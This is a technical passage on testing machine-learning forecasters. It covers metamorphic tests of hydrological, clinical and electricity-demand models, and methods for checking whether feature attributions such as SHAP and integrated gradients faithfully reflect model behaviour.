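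The statement must include the temperature range. At 20 °C the same change doesn't affect the toy forecast, and a test without the range would count that as a failure. The engineer also has to specify which day's temperature changes. In Hirose's model, yesterday's heat lowers today's forecast for a good reason, so "heat raises summer demand" holds for only some of its temperature inputs.

Hydrologists have written many such statements. Reichert, Ma and colleagues (*Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, 2024) and Wi and Steinschneider (*On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, 2024) tested how river-flow models respond to warmer weather. Li, Li and colleagues (*HydroTuring*, 2026) published 37 physical tests for these models. The table gives one example of each kind of expectation from their work.

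| Kind | Statement | Where it holds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | With the same rain, 1 °C of warming lowers river flow | Catchments without snow, and changes too small to alter vegetation or soil | Reichert and colleagues |
| Shape | Runoff keeps rising as the largest storm grows to 2, 5 and 10 times its size | Storms that bring more water than the soil can absorb | HydroTuring |
| Lag | The flood peak comes later in larger catchments, within a factor of 2 of a standard travel-time formula | Rivers without dams that hold the water back | HydroTuring |
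| Size | 4 °C of warming lowers average flow by 6% to 9% | Great Lakes basins with unchanged rain, if the estimate of evaporation rests on available energy | Wi and Steinschneider |
| No effect | Moving every date by 28 years leaves the flow unchanged | Natural catchments, but not electricity demand, where the year stands for growth in population and appliances | HydroTuring |
| Conserved quantity | Rain minus evaporation and runoff equals the change in stored water, to within 5% of the rain | Models that report every store and flow, including water that people withdraw | HydroTuring |

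### What a failure means depends on the source of the expectation

Physical laws are the strongest source of expectations to test. HydroTuring includes a demonstration with two simple catchment models fitted to the same flow record. One conserves water, while the other loses 15% of it to a sink that does not appear in its outputs. They scored 0.97 and 0.93 respectively on the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than forecasting the average flow every day. Hydrologists would rate both scores as very good, but a water-balance test immediately distinguishes the models. Because real catchments do not destroy water, a failure points to a fault in the model or the test, not in the expectation that water is conserved.

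The test itself can be at fault. In *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to check whether a neural network that simulates fluid flow conserves mass. On their coarse grid, even the reference solution appeared to gain and lose fluid, so they could not justify an absolute limit on such errors and postponed the test. They rejected their version of the rule for air flowing around a wing because it assumes that the fluid does not compress.

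Measured effects make weaker tests because they come from a particular place and period. Jayanetti and Kalia's estimate of the temperature effect describes Ontario, and a forecasting model for another grid could fail to match it and still be right. The measurement may also be confounded, like the summer temperature effect in the Great Plains data. When a model fails such a test, the engineer has to check both whether the model is wrong and whether the measurement applies to this grid.

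Expert consensus is an even weaker basis for a test. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, drew up 12 tests for models that predict death, deterioration or sepsis in intensive care, and gave a source for each. They cite a clinical guideline for most of the tests, such as the test that a high blood lactate level raises the predicted risk of death. They plan to revise or drop any test on which fewer than 80% of reviewing physicians agree. For one test, they cite only "consensus": moving a patient's record to a different type of intensive care unit should not change the predicted risk. This test looks doubtful, because hospitals send different kinds of patients to different units. When a model fails a test based on consensus, the experts may be wrong, and their agreement is limited reassurance if they all learned the same thing.

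Habit is the weakest source of expectations. An engineer may expect the load at the same hour last week to matter most only because every earlier model for the grid used it. If a new forecasting model barely responds to that input, the engineer has a reason to examine the model more closely, but not to reject it.

Some expectations are rules about how a model should behave rather than descriptions of the world. Wu and colleagues also tested whether changing a patient's recorded sex altered the predicted risk of heart disease. Heart disease is more common in middle-aged men than in women of the same age, so a model that fails this test because its prediction changes may be medically right. Whether the model should use sex is a policy question that medical evidence alone cannot settle.

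### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers developed metamorphic testing for programs whose correct output nobody knows. No record can show what tomorrow's demand would be if the day were 3 °C colder, but an engineer may know which way it would move. The procedure is short:

1. Take a real case x that meets the stated conditions.
2. Change one input by a fixed amount to get x′, along with any other input that could not stay as it was.
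3. Discard the pair if x′ is impossible.
4. Run the forecaster on both.
5. Compare the outputs under the written rule.
6. Repeat over many cases, and report how many cases took part, how many broke the rule and by how much.

For a change that should not lower the output, the rule is

$$f(x') \ge f(x) - \varepsilon$$

and for a change that should have no effect it is

$$|f(x') - f(x)| < \varepsilon$$

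where ε is a tolerance for numerical noise. On the cold holiday, lowering the temperature from 5 to 2 °C takes the toy forecast from 7,300 to 7,480 MW, so the model passes.

These tests are useful even when a model is accurate. In *Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Models in Hydrological Predictions Through Metamorphic Testing*, Yang and Chui (2021) tested several models that predict flood size in Germany against rules such as "more rain means more runoff". To their surprise, a model's accuracy was uncorrelated with how consistently its predictions followed the rules.

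The pilot study by Wu and colleagues illustrates why testers have to read results carefully. They trained three models on a public heart-disease dataset and tested them on 61 patients. All three ranked patients well, but when the researchers raised ST depression, a sign on a heart tracing of poor blood supply, the predicted risk fell for 77% to 87% of patients. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models learned directions that conflict with medical knowledge.

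That may be so, but when such a basic expectation fails so often, the tester should check the data first. The original dataset lists 139 of its 303 patients (46%) as having heart disease. Wu and colleagues give the share as 54.5%, which is close to the share *without* disease, and copies of the dataset with reversed labels are in circulation. If they used one, their models were predicting the absence of disease, and the score should fall when the heart tracing is worse. The test would still have found a serious error, but in the labels rather than in what the models learned from them.

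They also planted an error by reversing the sign of blood pressure and retraining. The standard accuracy measure barely changed. The metamorphic test for blood pressure then had no records to check, because every changed record fell below the lowest plausible pressure and the filter in step 3 removed it, so the violation rate was zero. Wu and colleagues warn that this zero does not mean the model passed, and anyone who saw only the rate would have taken the broken model for the best one.

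### Rain and warming in twelve river basins

Reichert and colleagues compared an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that carries information from one time step to the next, with two conceptual models, GR4neige and HBV. The conceptual models represent a catchment as a few connected stores of water. They trained the LSTM on 671 basins across the United States together and fitted the conceptual models to each basin separately. The LSTM matched observed flows better overall.

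For the tests they picked 12 basins in which every model had fitted well, with efficiencies of at least 0.82 on the years used for fitting. Four were low and warm, four were very high and snowy, and four lay in between. They made two changes, 10% more rain and 1 °C more warmth, and calculated how the modelled flow Q responded:

$$\Delta Q_P = Q(1.1P,\, T) - Q(P,\, T), \qquad \Delta Q_T = Q(P,\, T + 1\,^\circ\mathrm{C}) - Q(P,\, T)$$

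P is the series of daily rain and snow, and T is the series of temperatures. More rain should raise the flow, mostly during wet spells. Warming should lower the flow in the warm basins, especially in summer, because more water evaporates. In the snowy basins, warming should raise the flow in winter and early spring, because snow melts sooner, and lower it afterwards, because less snow is left. The researchers used simple changes rather than realistic climate scenarios so that experts could say what should happen.

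All the models responded to rain as expected. With warming in the low basins, the conceptual models forecast lower flows, with brief exceptions, but the LSTM often forecast higher flows, particularly during floods.

The LSTM could have been right, because it had been trained on hundreds of different landscapes and might have learned how vegetation adapts to warmth, which the conceptual models leave out. The conceptual models also give the experts little independent support, since both rest on the same hydrological knowledge. So Reichert and colleagues retrained the LSTM on fewer basins, using five random seeds each time. With the 515 basins below 1,000 m, its response to warming still had the wrong sign most of the time, and with the 361 below 500 m it still failed. With the 211 below 300 m, the response turned negative almost throughout, and the model passed.

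This is stronger evidence than the original failure because it shows a fault regardless of what the experts believe. The catchment and its weather stayed the same and every version fitted the observed flows very well, but the sign of the warming effect depended on whether the training data included mountains. The result also counts against the idea that more training data always helps, although cutting the set further worsened the fit. With four hand-picked basins in each class, the study can show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

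In the high basins every model passed the test of direction, but the LSTM's responses were smaller and smoother than those of the conceptual models. That test cannot show which size is right, and size may matter most to a reservoir manager planning for earlier snowmelt.

Wi and Steinschneider found a way to test the size of a model's response to warming. Flow models often take evaporative demand as an input, which is the amount of water the air would take up if the ground had enough. One common formula calculates it almost entirely from temperature and exaggerates its rise in a warmer climate. Another uses the energy available at the surface and gives a smaller rise. A model that has learned how demand affects water loss should therefore predict less loss when it is given the second estimate.

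They warmed the weather of 212 Great Lakes watersheds by 4 °C. Average flow in three process-based models fell by 17% to 25% under the temperature formula, but by only 6% to 9% under the energy formula. An ordinary LSTM given the energy-based estimate still forecast a fall of 20%, probably because it relied on the past correlation between temperature and water loss. It would have passed a sign test, much as Iyer's retail forecasters passed a check on the direction of price effects while overestimating lift. The 6% to 9% benchmark is itself uncertain because it comes from other models, not measurements. In weather forecasting, the derivatives of a physics-based model, obtained from its adjoint, can similarly supply expected effect sizes.

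### HydroTuring and a flood forecaster

The 37 tests in HydroTuring, called probes, are controlled experiments on invented weather. Twenty-four concern water, seven energy and six momentum. A random seed generates new weather for each run, so a model cannot have memorised it. Most probes use three or five seeds and one uses twelve, and a model has to pass on every seed. A single seed can easily miss a defect. One deliberately broken model, which never lets runoff exceed 25 mm a day, passed the extreme-rain probe on four of ten seeds.

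A probe entered the benchmark only if models that obey the law exactly passed it and models with a planted defect failed it for the intended reason. This check used 18 exact models and 59 broken ones, all built or adapted for the purpose. It also helps to set the limits. On the water-balance probe, the exact models lose almost nothing and the leaky one loses 15%, so the conventional limit of 5% clearly separates them.

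Only three of the 28 models with results on at least five probes passed every probe, and all three were exact reference models. The other process-based models passed 76% of the probes that applied to them, and the AI-based models passed 74%.

One of the AI-based models was an LSTM with publicly released weights, from the family behind Google's global flood forecasts. It reports only runoff and river discharge, so 26 of the 37 probes could not apply to it. It passed five of the remaining 11. It did not respond to a storm before the storm arrived, it settled down under constant weather, it kept runoff within the limits set by the rain, it gave more runoff from wetter ground, and its results did not depend on the catchment's area. It failed these six:

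| Change | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Air 3 °C warmer or cooler | Runoff moves the other way, by at least 0.10 mm per mm of change in evaporative demand | 0.088 |
| Snow falls as rain instead | Total runoff changes by no more than 5% of that rain | −8.4% |
| 120 mm of rain added on one day | Runoff on later days never drops below the unchanged run | 0.18 mm per day below |
| Largest storm grows up to tenfold | At least 10% of the added rain runs off | 7% (35 of 526 mm) |
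| No rain for two years | Runoff keeps falling | Steady at about 0.3 mm per day |
| Same weather in hourly instead of daily steps | Runoff differs by no more than 10% of the rain | 73.8% |

### Near misses, unfamiliar inputs and good models that fail

Some of these six failures are more serious than others. On the warming probe, the LSTM moved in the right direction on all five seeds, for both warmer and cooler air, but fell short of the limit on three. The value of 0.088 comes from one of those three, which would have passed with a limit of 0.08. An exact model scored 0.20. This suggests that the LSTM responds to warming, but less than half as strongly as the exact model. Part of its sensitivity to climate also comes from fixed inputs that describe the catchment's long-term climate, and its response grew when the researchers adjusted those inputs for warming as well.

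By contrast, the extreme-rain result of 7% would fail under any sensible limit. The exact model sent between 56% and 100% of the added rain into the river. The soil in the test catchment can hold only 320 mm, so it cannot have absorbed all of an extra 526 mm. A list of passes and failures hides this difference, which is a good reason to publish the measured value beside every verdict, as HydroTuring does.

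A limit that is right for one catchment can also be wrong for another. In a desert, evaporation depends on the available water and hardly at all on demand, so a correct model might respond to warming by much less than 0.10. The rule about added rain also has an exception, because larger flood waves travel faster, as Reichert and colleagues point out. After a short storm on a long river, extra rain can make the peak pass sooner and leave the flow lower for a while. This probably matters little in HydroTuring's catchment of 250 km², but on a large river the rule could reject a correct model.

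Requiring a model to pass every test also makes false rejections add up. If each of 37 independent tests wrongly rejected a good model 1% of the time, the model would have a 31% chance of failing at least one. HydroTuring's three exact models passed all 74 of their scored tests, so its limits seem loose enough for exact physics. Someone who writes a dozen tests for a noisy demand forecaster would need to try them on a model known to be good to get similar reassurance.

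Failures on inputs from outside the training range are harder to judge. The LSTM has no input for the length of a time step and treats each hourly rate of rain as a day's total, so its failure on hourly weather only matters if somebody plans to give it hourly data. Failure on unprecedented storms matters whatever its cause, because warning of them is a large part of a flood forecaster's job. Li, Li and colleagues concede that they cannot always tell a physical violation from a failure caused by an unfamiliar setting. Their catchment is invented, and they had to fill in many of the LSTM's usual inputs with derived or average values. For another model, a reasonable choice about one missing attribute changed two verdicts.

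Changing only one input can create an impossible case even when every value is within its normal range. One of the clinical tests from Wu and colleagues raises a patient's SOFA score by two points. Doctors calculate this score from organ measurements, so if the model also receives those measurements, the new score no longer matches them. A filter that checks each value separately won't detect this. To avoid the mismatch, the tester has to change the measurements and recalculate the score.

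### Fixing the rules first

The warming probe shows how much freedom a tester has after seeing a result. The tester could move the limit from 0.10 to 0.08 or leave out a basin with unusual soil, and either could look like a reasonable correction. An expert could also find a reason for a surprising effect, as happened with the December weekdays in the 2025 load study. Any of these may be justified, but passing a test is very weak evidence for a model if the tester can change the rules after seeing the result.

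Li, Yang and colleagues record each test on a card before running it. Here is a card in that spirit for a demand forecaster, with invented numbers:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Expectation and source | Colder weather raises demand on working days (measured effect) |
| Cases | Every working day in the test year between 0 and 12 °C |
| Change | Tomorrow's temperature 3 °C lower in every hour, yesterday's load and weather unchanged |
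| Exclusions | Days on which the new temperature is below the coldest in the training data |
| Measurement | Change in the day's average forecast |
| Tolerance | 20 MW, which exceeds the difference between repeated runs |
| Pass rule | A rise of more than 20 MW on at least 95% of days, for each of five trained copies of the model |
| Minimum | With fewer than 30 days left, the result is "not tested" |
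| If it fails | Check the units and sign of the temperature field before blaming the model |

Besides pass and fail, their verdicts cover cases that fall outside the rule's conditions, differences smaller than the measurement error, and evidence too thin to decide. One of their tests checked whether mirroring the scene also mirrored the simulated flow around a cylinder. The simulator failed, but the cylinder in the data sat 7.2 mm off centre, so the rule did not strictly apply. The researchers then built symmetric grids without a cylinder, on which the rule holds exactly. The simulator failed all 18 runs on these grids, so the lopsided grid could not be the only cause.

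Rules fixed in advance can still be changed, as long as the change is visible. HydroTuring requires approval and a new version number for any new limit for an accepted probe, because the new limit alters every earlier result. If the rules are public, a developer can train a model to satisfy them without improving its physics in general, so HydroTuring lets an evaluator add private probes. A grid operator buying a forecaster could similarly withhold a few test cards from the vendor until the model is final.

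## Testing whether the explanation reports what the model does

Metamorphic tests check how a forecasting model behaves, but not whether the attribution shown with its forecast is accurate. If the attribution gives temperature the largest score, an engineer still needs to know whether temperature affected the forecast more than the other inputs did. The engineer can test this by removing inputs, introducing an effect of known size or randomising the model, then checking whether the scores are consistent with the results.

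### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes the inputs that an attribution ranks highest and measures how far the forecast moves. An insertion test starts from the reference input and restores the actual values in the same order. Researchers first used both on image classifiers, where they track the probability of the predicted class. A forecast can move either way, so the forecasting version uses the size of the change:

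$$D(k) = |f(x) - f(x^{-k})|, \qquad I(k) = |f(x) - f(x^{+k})|$$

Here $x^{-k}$ is the actual input with its k top-ranked values set to the reference, and $x^{+k}$ is the reference with those k values restored. If the ranking is good, D rises quickly and I falls quickly. The tester repeats both with many random orders and averages the difference over all n steps:

$$G_{del} = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[D(k) - \bar D_{rand}(k)\bigr], \qquad G_{ins} = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[\bar I_{rand}(k) - I(k)\bigr]$$

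A positive gap means that the ranking beat a random order.

An additive toy forecaster predicts 1,000 MW more for a cold, dark, windy day than for the reference day. Yesterday's load accounts for 400 MW of the difference, temperature for 300, cloud for 200 and wind for 100. Ranking A lists the inputs in that order, and ranking B lists them as temperature, cloud, load and wind. The table gives the change in the forecast, in MW, as the inputs are removed.

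| Inputs deleted | Ranking A | Ranking B | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 300 | 250 |
| 2 | 700 | 500 | 500 |
| 3 | 900 | 900 | 750 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average | 750 | 675 | 625 |

The deletion gap is 125 MW for A and 50 MW for B. The insertion gaps are the same, because restoring an input in an additive forecaster exactly reverses the change caused by deleting it. If inputs interact, the two tests can give different gaps, since deletion starts from the actual day and insertion from the reference.

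Ranking B passes both tests even though it puts the most influential input third. Of the 24 possible orders, 11 beat the random average.

### Thirty grocery series

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Glib Kechyn, September 2026) applies both tests to a retail forecaster. The data cover 1,688 days at the grocery chain Corporación Favorita and contain 174,685 series, each the sales of one item in one store. A single network forecasts all the series, using 90 days of sales and a daily promotion flag to predict the next 16 days. Its design follows WaveNet, an audio-generating network that stacks filters reaching progressively further into the past.

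Kechyn drew 30 series at random, ranked their input positions by attributed importance, and compared each ranking with a random order.

| Test | Mean gap | Standard deviation between series | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.217 | 0.24 | 0.00003 |
| Insertion | 0.271 | 0.44 | 0.003 |

On average, the scores carry information about the model, and chance is a poor explanation for the result. But the gaps vary widely between series. If they follow a normal distribution, about 18% of series have a negative deletion gap and 27% a negative insertion gap, which means a random order would have done better on those series than the order given by the scores.

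A merchant who wants to rely on one forecast's explanation should therefore run the test on that forecast. An input of 90 days and two channels has 180 positions, so comparing the ranking with 199 random orders takes about 36,000 runs of the network. That is feasible for a small network, but not for a model that needs minutes per explanation. Deleting whole weeks instead of single days would require far fewer runs.

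The study also repeated the evaluation with five random seeds. The deletion gap stayed between 0.216 and 0.263 and the insertion gap between 0.269 and 0.284. The seeds changed only the sample of background data that SHAP uses to fill in missing inputs. The network was the same each time, so the repeats don't test whether a retrained network would get similar explanations.

### Two attributions in one paper

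Readers also have to check which attribution the tests support, because Kechyn uses two. The main method reveals named groups of inputs, such as the seasonal pattern, the recent trend and promotions, in a fixed order. It credits each group with the change in the forecast:

$$c_k = f(m_k) - f(m_{k-1})$$

where $m_k$ is the input with the first k groups revealed. The second method, a gradient-based version of SHAP, scores every position separately. The deletion and insertion tests rank positions, and their seeds redraw the SHAP background, so they appear to have tested the SHAP scores. If so, the gaps of 0.217 and 0.271 are not evidence for the grouped contributions that the paper recommends.

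Each grouped contribution is a measured difference between two forecasts, so in one sense it needs no test of faithfulness. But it depends on the order in which the groups are revealed, as temperature's contribution did in the toy forecaster's cold holiday example. Kechyn acknowledges this and reports one order. A user could also compute the contributions in the reverse order and treat a large difference between the two sets of results as a sign that the groups interact.

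The paper prefers groups because SHAP scores summed within a group can be near zero when the group has few positions or its scores cancel out. An item that is almost always on promotion can then appear not to depend on promotions. Yet the paper uses SHAP scores to measure how much the network relies on promotions. For 40 series with promotions on 15% to 85% of days, it divides the average absolute score on promotion days by the average on other days. The median ratio was 1.02, the mean was 2.70, and about a fifth of the series had a ratio above 2. Kechyn concludes that promotions matter little to most forecasts.

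The ratio is weak evidence that the network relies little on the promotion flag. If the scores belong to the flag, its effect is a constant β, and half the days in the background data have promotions, then the flag scores +β/2 on promotion days and −β/2 on other days. The ratio of their magnitudes is therefore 1 however large β is. Low reliance is still plausible, because adding the flag lowered the network's error only from 0.6137 to 0.6102. Switching the flag off and forecasting again would have measured the reliance directly.

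### Harder opponents than a random order

Even a large gap doesn't show how good a ranking is. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, point out that the best method in a deletion test may still fall far short of the best possible ranking. In the toy example, B reaches only 50 MW, while A reaches 125 MW. Nobody can try every deletion order on a real forecaster, but at each step a tester can delete whichever remaining input moves the forecast most. The resulting curve is at least a useful benchmark.

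*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) uses a stricter pass rule for explanations of MOMENT, a foundation model for time series. The test replaced the top-ranked past values, or lags, with the dataset's mean. A forecast step passed only if this changed the forecast by at least a minimum amount, and by a set margin more than replacing random or bottom-ranked lags did. The table gives the percentage of forecast steps that passed.

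| Ranking | Electrical transformers | Exchange rates | Influenza | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| Attention weights | 21.8 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 54.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 |
| TimeSHAP (SHAP for sequences) | 99.1 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 64.8 |
| Semantic flow (their method) | 99.1 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 96.3 |

The random row shows how often a meaningless ranking passes. Semantic flow, in the last row, measures how much the network's internal state changes as its window moves forward in time. Its printed formula keeps a running total of non-negative terms from one lag to the next, so it ranks the lags in the same order for every forecast. If the code follows the formula, this fixed ranking came first or equal first on three of the four datasets.

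That is possible because forecasters tend to depend on the same stretches of the past regardless of the day. A fixed order also deletes one unbroken stretch, which may disturb the network more than the scattered gaps that a random order leaves. So an attribution for a forecaster should also beat simple fixed orders, such as "most recent value first", with blocks of the same length. Otherwise it may not provide any information specific to the forecast that the user wants explained.

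### Holes in a load curve

Deleting a point from a time series usually creates an off-manifold input. Suppose load rises from 6,000 MW at night to 10,000 MW at 6 p.m., with an average of 8,000 MW. Replacing the 6 p.m. value with zero imitates a blackout, and replacing it with the average creates a one-hour drop of 2,000 MW at the evening peak. The forecast may change sharply because of the drop itself, and the 6 p.m. value will then be scored as important. Impossible combinations of inputs cause the same problem for interventional scores.

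Haag, Hopf and Staake (2026), in *Validating Explainer Methods*, replaced household characteristics with their means when they tested explanations of electricity demand, because zero would have meant a home with no occupants or no floor area. For time series, a typical value for the hour is better still. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, reset a deleted value to

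$$\tilde x_t = \mu + \sigma\,Q_{t \bmod W}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the input window, W is the length of the cycle and Q is the usual standardised value at that point in it. The 6 p.m. load then becomes an ordinary 6 p.m. load. The drawback is that the test now sees only departures from the usual pattern. On a perfectly ordinary day it would delete almost nothing, even from a forecaster that depends heavily on the daily cycle.

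A replacement rule can also favour one of the methods being compared. Zheng and colleagues built the same rule into their own forecaster, so their test treats missing values the way their method does, while rival methods may treat them differently. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes a fairer test for a classifier, using three replacement rules, with random and reversed rankings as controls. If the best-scoring method changes with the rule, the test has not established which attribution is more faithful.

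Neighbouring hours also carry nearly the same information. Deleting 3 p.m. may change the forecast little, even when the network relies heavily on the afternoon, because the network can get the same information from 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. Deleting blocks of several hours removes more of this shared information and leaves fewer jagged edges, but it loses detail within the block. The block length should be the same for all methods. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) keeps it constant so that no method gains an advantage by scoring the signal at the same resolution as the test.

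Testers should delete the low-ranked inputs as well as the high-ranked ones. Simic, Sabol and Veas (2022) found in *Perturbation Effect* that the most common deletion measure misleads on time series if it ignores the low-ranked inputs. If a network's output changes sharply when any input is deleted, deleting only the high-ranked inputs will make any ranking look correct. Deleting the low-ranked ones too shows whether the network has this problem.

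### When correct scores cancel

If the day in the toy example is mild, temperature lowers the forecast by 300 MW instead of raising it. Ranking A still orders the inputs correctly by the size of their effects. Deleting yesterday's load lowers the forecast by 400 MW, but deleting temperature next raises it by 300 MW, leaving a net change of only 100 MW. Over the four steps, the change under ranking A now averages 300 MW, less than the 312.5 MW for a random order. A worse ranking that puts temperature last averages 525 MW.

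Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, showed that the way points are ranked can change which explanation method scores better in a deletion test. They explained a model that predicts deaths in hospital, deleted the top 10% of points and measured the share of predictions that stayed the same, with a lower share being better. When they ranked integrated gradients by absolute size, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same, compared with 93.0% for Extrmask, a method that learns which points to mask. When they ranked the same integrated gradients by sign, the figure fell to 85.5%, which was better than Extrmask's.

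Their remedy adds up the change at every step, whatever its direction. For a forecast this becomes

$$CPD_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\bigl|f(x^{-k}) - f(x^{-(k+1)})\bigr|$$

After two deletions on the mild day, ranking A scores 700 MW and the worse ranking scores 600 MW. The sum has to stop early because, in an additive forecaster, every deletion order ends at the same total. On the hospital data, integrated gradients ranked by size scored 0.342 and Extrmask scored 0.204. Jang and colleagues warn that a method can inflate this score by alternating positive and negative points. The sum also includes every erratic jump caused by impossible inputs, so deleted values still need sensible replacements.

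Haag and colleagues test the two directions separately. They replace the input with the highest positive score and expect the forecast to fall, then replace the one with the most negative score and expect it to rise. On data from 1,262 Irish households, all four explanation methods passed on average. Two of them, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each prediction, explained the same tree ensemble. Replacing the inputs SHAP picked moved the forecasts about 6% further down and 15% further up than replacing LIME's. The other two methods explained different models, so a larger shift there may only mean that the model is more sensitive. The test also covers just one input in each direction, so it doesn't check the rest of the ranking.

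### Planting an effect

Deletion tests never reveal the right answer. Known-answer tests do, because the tester puts it there. Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, did this with feature injection on Walmart sales from the M5 forecasting competition, which they grouped into 70 daily series by store and department. The procedure has four steps:

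1. Invent an input and its effect. In their illustration, raising an item's price from $10 to $11 lowers demand by 10 units.
2. Add the effect to the recorded data, so that demand of 102 units becomes 92.
3. Retrain the model with the invented price among its inputs.
4. Compare the price's SHAP values with the planted effects.

The correlation of 0.961 shows that SHAP tracked the direction and relative size of the planted effect. But a correlation doesn't change if every score doubles, and the two sets of values were on different scales, which Zhao and Ma attribute to how they constructed the effect. A merchant who needs to know how many units a price change adds would also want the slope and the average error. The result covers only the planted input's own effect, not its interactions with other inputs. If the planted price varies independently of the other inputs, it is also an easier test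 than two correlated lags would be.

AutoGluon, a system that combines many forecasting models, made the forecasts that users see. Zhao and Ma trained a second model, the tree ensemble LightGBM, to imitate AutoGluon, and explained the imitation. The injection test retrained only LightGBM, so it also did not check whether the explanations hold for AutoGluon. *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) likewise explains a tree ensemble that copies the forecaster.

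An imitation can match the forecasts and still rely on different inputs, as the two models with duplicate thermometers did. It can also fail to match them, and Zhao and Ma found that their imitation was least accurate for erratic series. They offer an optional correction that rescales the imitation's scores to fit the original forecast, but admit that it has no theoretical support. Suppose the average forecast is 100, the imitation forecasts 110 and AutoGluon forecasts 90. The correction multiplies every score by −1, so an input that raised the forecast now appears to have lowered it. It would be safer to withhold the explanation for that forecast.

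### Generated data, and why a score of 0.8 may be good

Researchers have also generated whole datasets with known answers. As Iyer recounts, Ismail and colleagues did so for time series in 2020 and found that explanation methods designed for images often failed to find the important time steps. Mamalakis and colleagues built a benchmark for climate forecasting in 2022. They generated a million maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 points, and gave the points the correlations seen in real observations. An invented climate variable depended on the map through a sum of separate functions:

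$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}), \qquad C_i(0) = 0$$

Each function was a series of connected straight lines with different slopes, so warming could have a different effect from cooling. With zero as the reference, the true contribution of point i is $C_i(x_i)$.

A neural network trained on 900,000 of the maps explained 99% of the variance in the rest. The researchers then correlated each method's scores with the true contributions. The correlation averaged about 0.8 for both integrated gradients and switching off one point at a time, but almost zero for the plain gradient. The gradient was computed correctly, but a climate scientist who reads it as a contribution can get the sign wrong over a whole ocean.

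Switching off a point in the invented function F changes the output by exactly $C_i(x_i)$, so the method would score 1 if it were applied to F. The shortfall to 0.8 must therefore come from the network, which forecast almost perfectly but used the correlated points somewhat differently from F. A linear regression that explained 65% of the variance supports this reading, since its scores reached a correlation of only about 0.55. When a model differs from F in this way, a faithful explanation of the model should differ from F's true contributions too.

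Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding the right XAI method* that the known answers for generated data only approximate what a trained network does. Such data can therefore expose a method that fails badly, but small differences between good methods mean little.

Later researchers have tried to make the generated data more realistic or easier to produce. *Hierarchical Industrial Demand Forecasting with Temporal and Uncertainty Explanations* (Kamarthi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds invented anomalies and dependencies to real demand data from a chemical company with over ten thousand products. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that places a pattern in a known window of a generated series, though it is meant for classifiers, not forecasting models.

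The right explanation is most clearly known when the engineer wrote the model's rule. The toy demand forecaster is enough for a first check. For the cold holiday, with the mild working day as its only reference, a Shapley program should return the scores worked out by hand earlier. If it returns anything else, the engineer has found a wrong reference, a swapped column or a bug before testing the real network. Passing doesn't prove that the program works on a network with millions of parameters.

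### Scrambling and retraining the model

Weight randomisation tests whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for image classifiers. The tester replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputes the explanation after each step. The randomised network can no longer forecast, so its explanation should stop resembling the original, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores should fall towards zero. Adebayo and colleagues found that some explanations hardly changed, which means that they reflected the input and not what the model had learned.

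For a tree ensemble, which has no layers of weights, the tester can shuffle the recorded outcomes and retrain.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it. A program would pass if it returned new random numbers every time or reported every score with the wrong sign. But a sound method can also fail. Integrated gradients depend partly on the input's distance from the reference, which stays the same when the weights change, so temperature may keep a large score on a freezing day under many sets of weights.

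This probably helps to explain a result from Bommer and colleagues, who trained networks to date maps of annual temperature. Integrated gradients and similar methods did well on faithfulness tests but worse on randomisation, while plain gradients did the reverse, so choosing by randomisation alone would have meant picking a method that did worse on faithfulness. The randomisation test is even less useful for explanations that are part of the model's structure. In Iyer's retail audit, it failed sound models and passed broken ones.

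Seed agreement asks instead whether the explanation survives retraining. The tester trains m copies of the forecaster that differ only in their random seed, explains the same forecasts with each, and averages the rank correlation ρ over all pairs of copies:

$$S = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{s<s'}\rho(a^{s}, a^{s'})$$

where $a^s$ is the list of scores from copy s. The agreement between the forecasts themselves belongs next to this figure. If the forecasts agree and the scores don't, the tester should explain one copy several times. Scores that still vary point to randomness in the explanation method, as happens with LIME, which samples artificial cases. If they are steady, the copies probably rely on different inputs, and an explanation that shows this is doing its job.

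Seed agreement is therefore not strictly a test of faithfulness. A temperature score copied from a textbook would agree perfectly across seeds, whatever the models did. A faithful explanation can also fail other stability tests. Haag and colleagues split their households into five similar groups and checked whether each input's scores varied equally in all of them. SHAP passed for all 14 inputs and linear regression for only two, although the regression's coefficients are the model and so can hardly be unfaithful to it. Seed agreement matters for claims about the world. An engineer fixing a single deployed forecaster can ignore the other seeds, but a scientist studying which weather variables drive demand can't publish a ranking that changes with the seed.

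### Explanations built into the model

Some forecasters produce their own explanation, which seems to make all this testing unnecessary. How much it guarantees depends on the design.

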